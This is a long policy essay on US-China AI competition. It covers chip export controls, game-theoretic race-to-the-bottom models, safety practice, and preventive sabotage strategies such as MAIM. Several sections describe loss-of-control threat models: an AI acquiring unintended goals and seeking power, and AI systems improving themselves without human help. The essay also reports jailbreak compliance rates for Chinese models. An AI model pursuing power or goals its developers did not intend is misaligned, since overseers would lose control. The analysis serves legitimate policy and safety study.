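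Public evidence is weakest on how much export controls reduce American influence abroad. The protests against the Diffusion Rule show that licences annoy friendly governments, and Malaysia and Brazil may now resent being treated as smuggling routes. But a country that wants large numbers of advanced AI chips has few other suppliers while Huawei can't meet demand in China. By Anthropic's reasoning, selling American chips to China could even help Huawei abroad, because it would free Chinese chips for export. The controls do less to limit the spread of Chinese models, which anyone who already has the hardware to run them can download for free.

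The next year should provide better evidence, but it will be easy to misread. If the gap in models grows to nine months, supporters of the controls will credit the remote-access rule and the crackdown on distillation, but part of the increase could come from American companies releasing models they had been holding back. To separate these effects, researchers would need to know how much compute Chinese labs lost after the data-centre deadline in February and whether their new models improved more slowly as a result.

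## Does racing push both sides to cut corners on safety?

One argument for export controls, besides keeping China weaker, is that a large American lead would make AI safer. Anthropic makes this argument in its paper on 2028. If Chinese labs were level with American ones or close behind, it says, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent tests, and governments might avoid regulating AI for fear of falling behind.

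This argument depends on safety work slowing developers down. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time, and chips that researchers use to study how to control a model can't also train a better one. Some specialists call this burden the "alignment tax". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical study of the AGI race, notes that some strategists see rigorous testing as too heavy a tax on America while it competes with China.

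### A disaster that both countries would share

The most serious risk in a race to superintelligence is loss of control, which means that people can no longer meaningfully constrain what a powerful AI does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes how this could happen. Developers may give a system the wrong goals, or it may learn goals slightly different from the ones they intended. A capable system might then seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and the paper doesn't take a side.

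Some argue that people who want to race have to take the danger seriously. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would defeat the armies of great powers. If so, losing control of it would also threaten the country that built it. For the winner to dominate, the advantage would have to arrive very suddenly, or rivals would keep up or step in. But a sudden jump leaves little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones. Someone who expects gradual progress can worry less about control, but has less reason to expect the winner to dominate.

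An uncontrolled superintelligence built in California would threaten Beijing as much as Washington. That gives both governments a reason to slow down, but it may not be enough to stop them racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the shared risk doesn't affect a country's decision about whether to move first. If a government expects its rival to build the same dangerous system anyway, it faces the danger whether it wins or loses, so it might as well try to win.

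### How a close race lowers safety

Most later writers start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

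A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows both teams' capabilities. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and that is also roughly its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The follower will therefore cut its safety and overtake if

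s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

So the leader can afford a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same result.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.1. Suppose the leader starts at 0.5. The follower could then win with a safety level just under 0.4, and it would prefer that to a rival's victory, which is worth nothing to it. The leader has to cut its safety in response, and this continues until its level reaches 0.1. The follower would then need to abandon all precautions just to draw level, so it gains nothing by going further. The leader wins, with a 90 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e) is 1, so the leader can take every precaution and still win.

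Nobody knows how to convert these leads into months. A rival could erase a lead of 0.1 by giving up a tenth of the full range of precautions. If skipping tests gains a lab only a few weeks, even a lead of a few months might be large on this scale.

The results change when teams don't know each other's position. Armstrong and his co-authors draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A higher µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

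| µ | Enmity | Teams know nothing, even about themselves | Each knows only its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that cuts its precautions might have won without doing so. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks. If teams also know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Sharing information can therefore reduce the danger when enmity between teams is low and increase it when enmity is high.

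*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) concludes instead that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In its model, two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Once the best AI passes a steadily rising safety threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If one speeds up, the other can respond, and that prospect helps keep both slow. But a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a model can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

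The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so a team that learns its rival's position can only use it to decide how many corners to cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly, so they can also use information to check that a rival is still holding back. This seems closer to the real competition, in which labs release several models a year and keep new ones private for weeks or months. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their model might also apply to the United States and China.

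In their model, the risk of disaster might have to be very high before it restrains a company. If racing together makes both firms' profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than keeping pace with safety, holding back together is more profitable only when racing brings a disaster risk of roughly 10 percent a year or more. The threshold is so high partly because the firms count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, a smaller risk would be enough to restrain them.

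### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Both end up worse off than if they had held back, but neither can gain by holding back alone. Katzke and Futerman say the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. The difference is in the order of the top two outcomes:

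| A state's preference | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best | race while the other holds back | both hold back |
| Second | both hold back | race while the other holds back |
| Third | both race | both race |
| Worst | hold back while the other races | hold back while the other races |

A state in a prisoner's dilemma breaks an agreement as soon as it thinks it can get away with it, while a state in a trust dilemma wants to keep the agreement as long as it expects the other side to do the same.

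Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma by giving a state a payoff of 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. This is why they think even inspections that are far from perfect could prevent a race. But the 10 is illustrative, and if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead, each state would need to be at least 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back.

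They also give an example in which a rational state would race. In it, America thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. A treaty that lowered the chance of China building it below 10 percent would reverse the decision, even if America became no more worried about losing control.

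Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the size of the gains and losses. In a study for RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out the condition. The first country to build AGI gets A, the second gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of coming first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. When it is smaller, there are two stable outcomes, one where both countries hold back and one where both accelerate.

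If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and the slower country has a 30 percent chance of winning, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. The expected gain is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. If racing causes each country a loss of 1, both race. With a loss of 2, each would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Even a very large loss doesn't make a country hold back alone, because in the model it suffers the full loss as soon as its rival accelerates. If two reckless projects were more dangerous than one, a country would have more reason to stay careful even when its rival didn't.

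Katzke and Futerman have a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence to bring total victory and also thinks it would be hard to control. Their reply doesn't work against a government that believes its own engineers can control superintelligence. It also requires both governments to fear the technology, because if only China did, America would still want to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom, which is sensible because its conclusion depends so heavily on them.

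### When pausing pays

The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) produces both kinds of game, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be. The paper aims to show that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. Two of its seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

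Two states each decide whether to race or pause. Four variables affect the choice:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes all).
- The cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is relative to the value of winning safely, which is 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas it works like luck: the higher it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

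A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C in a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. "Pausing" in this model means developing slowly and carefully, since a state that pauses can still win.

The model has four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, either of those results is stable, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In Subversion, the leader pauses but the follower races to catch up.

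Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes all, and σ is 0.1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance to 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82 percent. (Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity.) If C is 3, racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or about 0.33. If both states pause, each gets 0.50, so neither wants to break the pause. The appendix's formulas give these payoffs for one state:

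| Cost of catastrophe, C | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Preemption |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Safe Harmony |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, and the second is a trust dilemma. In the third, a state prefers to pause even if its rival races. The game changes when the cost, C, passes about 1.59 and again at about 8.86. A government that took human extinction seriously would surely put C above 1.59, so a lot depends on whether it believes the 15 percent figure.

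That figure is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys, including one in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. But those researchers were estimating the danger from advanced AI in general, while the figure in the model should represent only the extra danger from racing instead of pausing. Lowering the risk to 5 percent raises the first dividing line from 1.59 to 2.93. This change doesn't isolate the effect of risk, because the same number also sets how much speed a state gains by racing, so lowering it also reduces the temptation to race.

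Dario Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk is not fixed, because developers can change it through how carefully they train models, how well they can look inside them and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. If he is right, a third option between racing and pausing matters a great deal. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding one, in which a state keeps developing AI but puts more effort into safety, though they expect it to be rational only under very specific conditions.

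They also argue that governments have become more worried about losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes Biden's 2023 executive order, the Bletchley summit in Britain that year, and the AI safety institutes that followed. But Trump has revoked the order and his administration rejects global governance of AI, so these examples are weak evidence about the US government in 2026.

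### Would a larger American lead make caution affordable?

Armstrong's formula supports Anthropic on this point. If enmity stays the same, a leader with twice the lead can maintain twice the level of safety, up to the maximum.

Jeffrey Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead produces safer outcomes. In ChinAI, he quotes a passage from the Armstrong paper about how adding competitors can sometimes reduce the danger. But that passage concerns the number of teams when each knows only its own capability, not the size of the leader's advantage. In the formula that does cover the leader's advantage, a larger lead reduces the danger.

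Ding's better objection is that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety, which he says Anthropic should at least admit. In Armstrong's terms, the controls might increase both the lead and the enmity. If the lead grew from 0.1 to 0.2 while enmity grew from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.2 and the policy would have achieved nothing. It is hard to say whether chip controls raise enmity anywhere near that much, but the question is at least as important as the size of the lead.

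The answer is more complicated in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The percentages below are the chances of catastrophe for different American leads, again with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. They are calculated from the paper's formulas, but the paper doesn't work through these cases itself.

| Lead | Cost of catastrophe is 2 | Cost of catastrophe is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | both pause (0%) or both race (15%) | both pause (0%) or both race (15%) |
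| 0.05 | both race (15%) | both pause (0%) or both race (15%) |
| 0.2 | America pauses, China races (5.7%) | both pause (0%) |
| 0.5 | America pauses, China races (0.4%) | both pause (0%) |

A large lead makes America careful in both columns. When the cost is 5, it also removes the danger of a race that neither side wants. But when the cost is 2, a small lead is worse than none, because China is just far enough behind to be unwilling to pause but still too close for America to ignore. So Anthropic could be right about a two-year lead, but extending a lead from two months to four might not help. The exact figures depend on the assumed 15 percent, and nobody knows where today's lead falls on this scale.

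A little evidence also comes from an experimental game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a two-player race. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

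The experiment didn't support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. Neither raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent nor players' general attitude to risk significantly affected how often they chose the unsafe move. In later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to take risks after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, which fits Anthropic's argument. But the effect of being ahead was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Each player also risked only their own winnings, while a disaster with superintelligence would hurt both countries.

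A bigger problem for Anthropic's argument is that the leading American labs are also racing each other. In Armstrong's model, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is of the second-ranked team. For OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that team is usually another American company. A two-year lead over DeepSeek wouldn't put OpenAI any further ahead of Anthropic. American companies may feel less enmity towards each other than the two governments do, but they still compete for the same customers and investors.

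The leader in Armstrong's model also gains nothing by winning by a wider margin, so it uses its whole lead for safety. A real company can use the same lead to sell more and raise more money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience, the harm a disaster does to others, and the contest between rivals. A lead mainly reduces the last. The leading company would still want its profits soon, and most of the damage from a disaster would still fall on other people.

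Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest when applied to governments. If China were two years behind, Washington could make all the American labs slow down together without worrying that a Chinese lab would overtake them. But the government would have to want to regulate, and the lead wouldn't give it a reason to. A president who saw the lead as proof that his light-touch approach was working might regulate even less.

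Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, accepts that America can't stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that America would still control AI that powerful. The second question is hard for Anthropic, which argues that the lead matters because AI will be very powerful, but also warns that people could lose control of such systems.

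### Safety practice in the two countries

American labs publish more safety testing than Chinese ones. According to Anthropic, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. None had disclosed tests of whether its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Labs may run tests without publishing them, so Chinese labs may do more testing than these figures show.

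Chinese models have also been easier to misuse. Anthropic cites tests by CAISI that used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528, released in May 2025, complied with 94 percent of clearly malicious requests, while the American models in the comparison complied with 8 percent. In April 2026, independent testers found that a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models did.

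Anthropic chose which results to cite, and it competes with both companies. Still, the gap between 94 percent and 8 percent is so large that a different technique would have to produce very different results to erase it. Better refusals would still offer limited protection in an open-weight model, because users can remove them.

These tests measure protection against misuse, which isn't the same as keeping a model under control. A model can refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still pursue goals its developers didn't intend. The American record on control is also poor, as the incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 showed. Chinese labs may have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

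It is also hard to tell whether racing explains the difference between the two countries. Chinese labs are behind, and in Armstrong's model a follower has to take more risks than the leader to win. But Chinese labs also have less money and fewer chips, and publishing weights helps them attract users. A lab with no American rival might skip expensive tests for the same reasons.

There are clearer signs of pressure inside American companies. In 2024 several prominent safety researchers left leading labs, including members of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, they said commercial release schedules were taking priority over safety. Their complaint was about commercial pressure rather than China. They had lost an internal argument about priorities, so they weren't neutral, but they knew how their companies made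 decisions.

Competition with China appears more directly in government policy. Rendall and colleagues point to the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to win the AI race. Pete Hegseth's January memo on military AI, the campaign against California's SB 1047 and the shortened testing period in Trump's June order fit the same pattern.

Hegseth's memo is the best evidence of the four, because he openly chose speed over safety and gave military competition as his reason. The June order is more ambiguous, because companies also had commercial reasons to want less delay. None of these cases shows how much less safety work anyone did as a result.

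Some developers have been careful despite the race. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners at first, even though Chinese labs were only months behind. That decision fits Anthropic's claim that a lead lets developers be cautious, but it also shows that a lead of less than a year can be enough to allow some kinds of caution. Withholding a finished model from the public reduces sales, but it sets a company back less than slowing down research would, because the company can still use the model to develop the next one.

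In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom" and that developers must slow the pace at which they make models more capable. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking Washington to support international work on the tools for slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is making AI more dangerous. But a company in first place has an obvious interest in everyone slowing down together, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

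These statements don't show which kind of game the companies are playing. In both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, every company prefers a joint slowdown to a race, so every company has a reason to call for a slowdown. The difference would appear only after a slowdown had begun. A company that could see its rivals holding back would do the same in a trust dilemma but speed up in a prisoner's dilemma.

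## Could the rivalry lead to sabotage or war?

A government that fears losing the AI race could hack or bomb its rival's data centres, or start a war while it still thinks it could win. No government is publicly known to have attacked another country's AI project to stop it from getting ahead. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but as part of a war that had already begun. The arguments about AI as a cause of war therefore rest on theory and history, mostly the history of nuclear weapons.

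### Why AI can sharpen a security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants war. Suppose America builds a large data centre to find and repair flaws in the software that runs its power grid. Chinese planners see chips that could just as easily find flaws in China's grid, so they build more of their own. The Americans take this as proof that they were right to worry.

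Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, applies the security dilemma to AI in the Perry World House collection. She draws on Robert Jervis, who argued that the dilemma is most severe when states can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones. They then assume the worst, and fighting now can start to seem safer than facing a stronger enemy later. Kreps thinks this uncertainty helps explain the repeated US-Soviet crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba from 1945 to 1962.

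A country's AI capabilities are harder to assess than its missile arsenal. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but not what the models inside can do. Even developers struggle to predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws, and a finished model can improve a good deal when they give it new tools. Rendall and colleagues point out that two governments could therefore disagree about which is stronger, and both could enter a confrontation expecting to win. One might also not know that the other had already broken into its computers.

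The possibility of sudden progress makes this worse. If AI starts to automate its own development, an accurate estimate of a rival's strength could become badly wrong within months. A country that falls behind in warships, by contrast, can watch the other side's shipyards and has years to respond.

Civilian and military AI also look alike. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Kreps, say the two are so intertwined that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to check whether it was keeping a promise about military AI. Few governments would allow such inspections.

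The US and Chinese governments do know something about each other's AI models, though. Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, so American testers can measure the models directly, and companies in both countries advertise their test scores. If Chinese labs stopped publishing their weights, whether to make money or because Beijing told them to, the US government would know less about what Chinese models can do and would probably worry more.

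### Is it an arms race?

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. She found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole isn't an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. A new warhead has one use, and it makes the other side less safe. But a Chinese hospital that uses AI to read scans doesn't threaten Americans, and the same software might help American patients too.

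Scholars accept that an arms race can take place within the wider competition, in areas such as drones or hacking tools. But using the term for the whole competition encourages officials to treat even chips used in hospitals as weapons.

Some of the works Hatz reviews use other comparisons. Stafford and colleagues combine the nuclear arms race with races for patents, in which being first brings a large reward. In their model, safety research can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Barnhart compares the AI rivalry to the space race, in which both superpowers spent heavily for prestige. That comparison is more reassuring, because losing the race to the Moon did not make the Soviet Union easier to invade.

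Hatz still defends the nuclear analogy, partly because it can show what won't work. A treaty that limits missiles depends on inspectors being able to count them. Anyone writing a similar treaty for AI would have to work out what inspectors need to count instead.

### When would a state attack first?

A preventive attack is a strike meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. The attacker expects to be weaker later and thinks no promise the rival makes today will protect it then, even though it doesn't think the rival is about to strike.

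*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines three scenarios in which AGI might lead to a preventive war. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack in order to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

For a state to attack, its leaders would have to believe that AGI brings enormous and lasting power, that the rival is close to building it, and that they can't catch up or steal it. They would also have to expect the attack to work and prefer its consequences to life under the rival's dominance.

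The case for an attack depends heavily on these beliefs. As a rough example, suppose a government considers nuclear war twice as bad as being dominated by its rival, and thinks that bombing the rival's data centres carries a 10 percent chance of nuclear war. Leaving aside other harms, the attack makes sense only if it reduces the risk of domination by more than 20 percentage points.

| What the government believes | Risk of domination if it waits | Risk if it attacks | Does attacking make sense? |
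|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is close, and bombing would cripple its project | 60% | 20% | Yes |
| The rival is close, but bombing would only delay it | 60% | 50% | No |
| AGI probably won't bring domination | 10% | 3% | No |

If the chance of nuclear war were 25 percent, the attack wouldn't make sense even in the first row. But a secret cyberattack might carry only a 1 percent chance of nuclear war, and would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of domination by just over 2 percentage points. A government can therefore find sabotage attractive without being very confident about AGI, which makes sabotage much more likely than open war.

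Nuclear weapons discourage a preventive attack in two ways. They make bombing a rival far more dangerous, and they make it less necessary because, as Fearon argues, a nuclear-armed country is very hard to conquer. The second reason is weaker if leaders think AI could defeat their nuclear deterrent, and most probably have little basis for judging whether it could. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who also contributed to the Perry World House collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

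The effect of uncertainty is harder to assess. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that not knowing what AGI will do might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong. This uncertainty might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger is vague. The second effect seems stronger for open war, since a leader who orders an attack accepts a certain, immediate danger to avoid a hypothetical one.

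This may also explain why an attack to keep a monopoly is more likely. A government that already has AGI knows how valuable it is, and AGI might give it better weapons for the attack. A government that is behind has to act on a forecast, usually from a weaker position. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve its brief nuclear monopoly, which is encouraging because it is the closest precedent. A later version of the working paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, refers to preventive "attacks" rather than the first version's "war", which leaves room for strikes that don't lead to a wider conflict.

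China's leaders may not share the beliefs that would lead to an attack. Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American AI closely, because American labs probably can't keep them out. But he also notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in America to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Such doubts make a preventive attack less likely for now. If the doubts proved wrong, China's leaders might change their minds suddenly and have little time to think.

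In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) writes that the AI race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". He sees this as a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders need to understand the technology, but the more powerful they believe it is, the more reason they have to fear a rival getting it first. Anthropic has itself told Washington that the lead could be decisive, in statements that people in Beijing can also read.

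Some American analysts already want to plan for an attack on a Chinese AI project. CNAS wants the government to run an exercise to work out when and how America might halt a Chinese AGI project. Jacob Stokes, who wrote its study of AGI, says that if China made a surprise breakthrough, Washington should consider military strikes on the data centres involved, possibly before the work was finished. Armed forces plan for many wars they never fight, but Chinese officials who read the study could reasonably conclude that they should hide their data centres or protect them better, which is how a security dilemma works.

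### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. It argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent dominance. If every power knows this, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon.

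The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But under MAIM, a state would sabotage its rival's project before it was finished, not in retaliation for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

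The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design the next generation without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes how a state that detected one would escalate from secret sabotage to open cyberattacks, and then to bombing or other physical attacks on data centres. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest response gives the other side a chance to back down.

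Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is realistic because frontier AI is easy to damage. Its data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most labs have poor security, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself, but protection would take time and money that it needs to stay competitive.

To keep the arrangement stable, states would tell each other in advance what would provoke them and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough of their projects to know that no recursion was under way. They would also avoid protecting their projects too heavily, because a rival could take that as preparation for a bid for dominance.

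The last condition is strange for a government to accept. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, explain that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for a rival state to see in and do damage. It is hard to imagine an American president defending that to Congress. Companies also have commercial reasons to prevent theft, and each security improvement they make would weaken the arrangement.

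Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in such a world as high, the same as if America raced for global dominance and higher than under today's light regulation. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as lower than in either of those cases, because sabotage would slow everyone down. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI, so they have little reason to favor a strategy that stops short of one.

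### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because nobody can mistake a nuclear explosion for anything else. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask when, during America's gradual progress in AI, China would decide it had to act. Each step would be slightly bigger than the last, and none would obviously justify an attack. According to MIRI, drawing the line at automated AI research doesn't help much, because any model that is unusually good at programming is probably also better at improving AI.

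Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect because a blackout is obvious, while people outside a lab may not notice when AI goes from doing 90 percent of the lab's research to doing all of it.

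Detection is a separate difficulty. MAIM's supporters say the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't threaten to sabotage something it needs the inspections to detect. It would have to threaten other targets instead, which looks a lot like blackmail. MIRI also warns that a recursion might go too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that states could agree to draw the line earlier if it proved faster.

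Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. Developers watch their training runs closely, so if someone corrupted one, they could go back to a saved copy from before the attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI data centres use different kinds of hardware and belong to different companies, and operators who noticed an attack could turn off the power. In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them.

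In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question whether the threat would deter anyone even if sabotage worked. A state that gives in to the threat has to stop its project, so it might as well continue and lose the project only if an attack succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Early sabotage would push the rival towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection, and a rival that still carried on would have revealed its intentions.

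That reply is a significant concession, because MAIM was proposed as a way to deter bids for dominance, and here it mostly makes them slower and more expensive. A delay could still be valuable if people used it to learn how to control the technology, but it wouldn't reassure a government that still expected to be dominated a year later.

Because America leads in AI, China would be the more likely saboteur, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that Washington can deter it with threats of its own. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use essentially the same threat to show that vague warnings work. If it is believable enough to protect the power grid, it could also protect OpenAI's data centres, which would make China's threat to attack them much less believable.

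Hendrycks and Khoja complain that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence. They have a point, since rival states will probably spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them whether or not anyone names the practice. MAIM is quite convincing as a prediction of low-level sabotage. But for it to bring stability, rivals would have to agree on red lines and let each other look inside their data centres, and governments that trusted each other that much would have much less need for sabotage.

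A rival may also prefer theft to destruction. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that stealing a model's weights is a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft also kills nobody and gives the thief a better model.

Others would rather prepare for a rival's AI than try to stop it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. A country that expected to survive coming second would have less reason to attack. Their strategy doesn't require China's consent, which is a big advantage over MAIM, but it offers little protection if superintelligence would overwhelm every defence.

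### Taiwan

China and the United States could go to war over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI. Beijing's claim to the island is much older than Taiwan's chip industry. But American AI companies depend on chips made in TSMC's factories there, so a Chinese blockade would harm America's AI industry even if that were not its purpose.

US reliance on chips made in Taiwan gives Washington another reason to defend the island, which might discourage Beijing from attacking. It also makes a crisis easier to misread. China could start by inspecting cargo ships, then add restrictions one at a time without clearly starting a war. Chinese leaders might mean this as pressure on Taiwan's government, while American officials might see an attempt to cut off their chips and feel they had to respond quickly.

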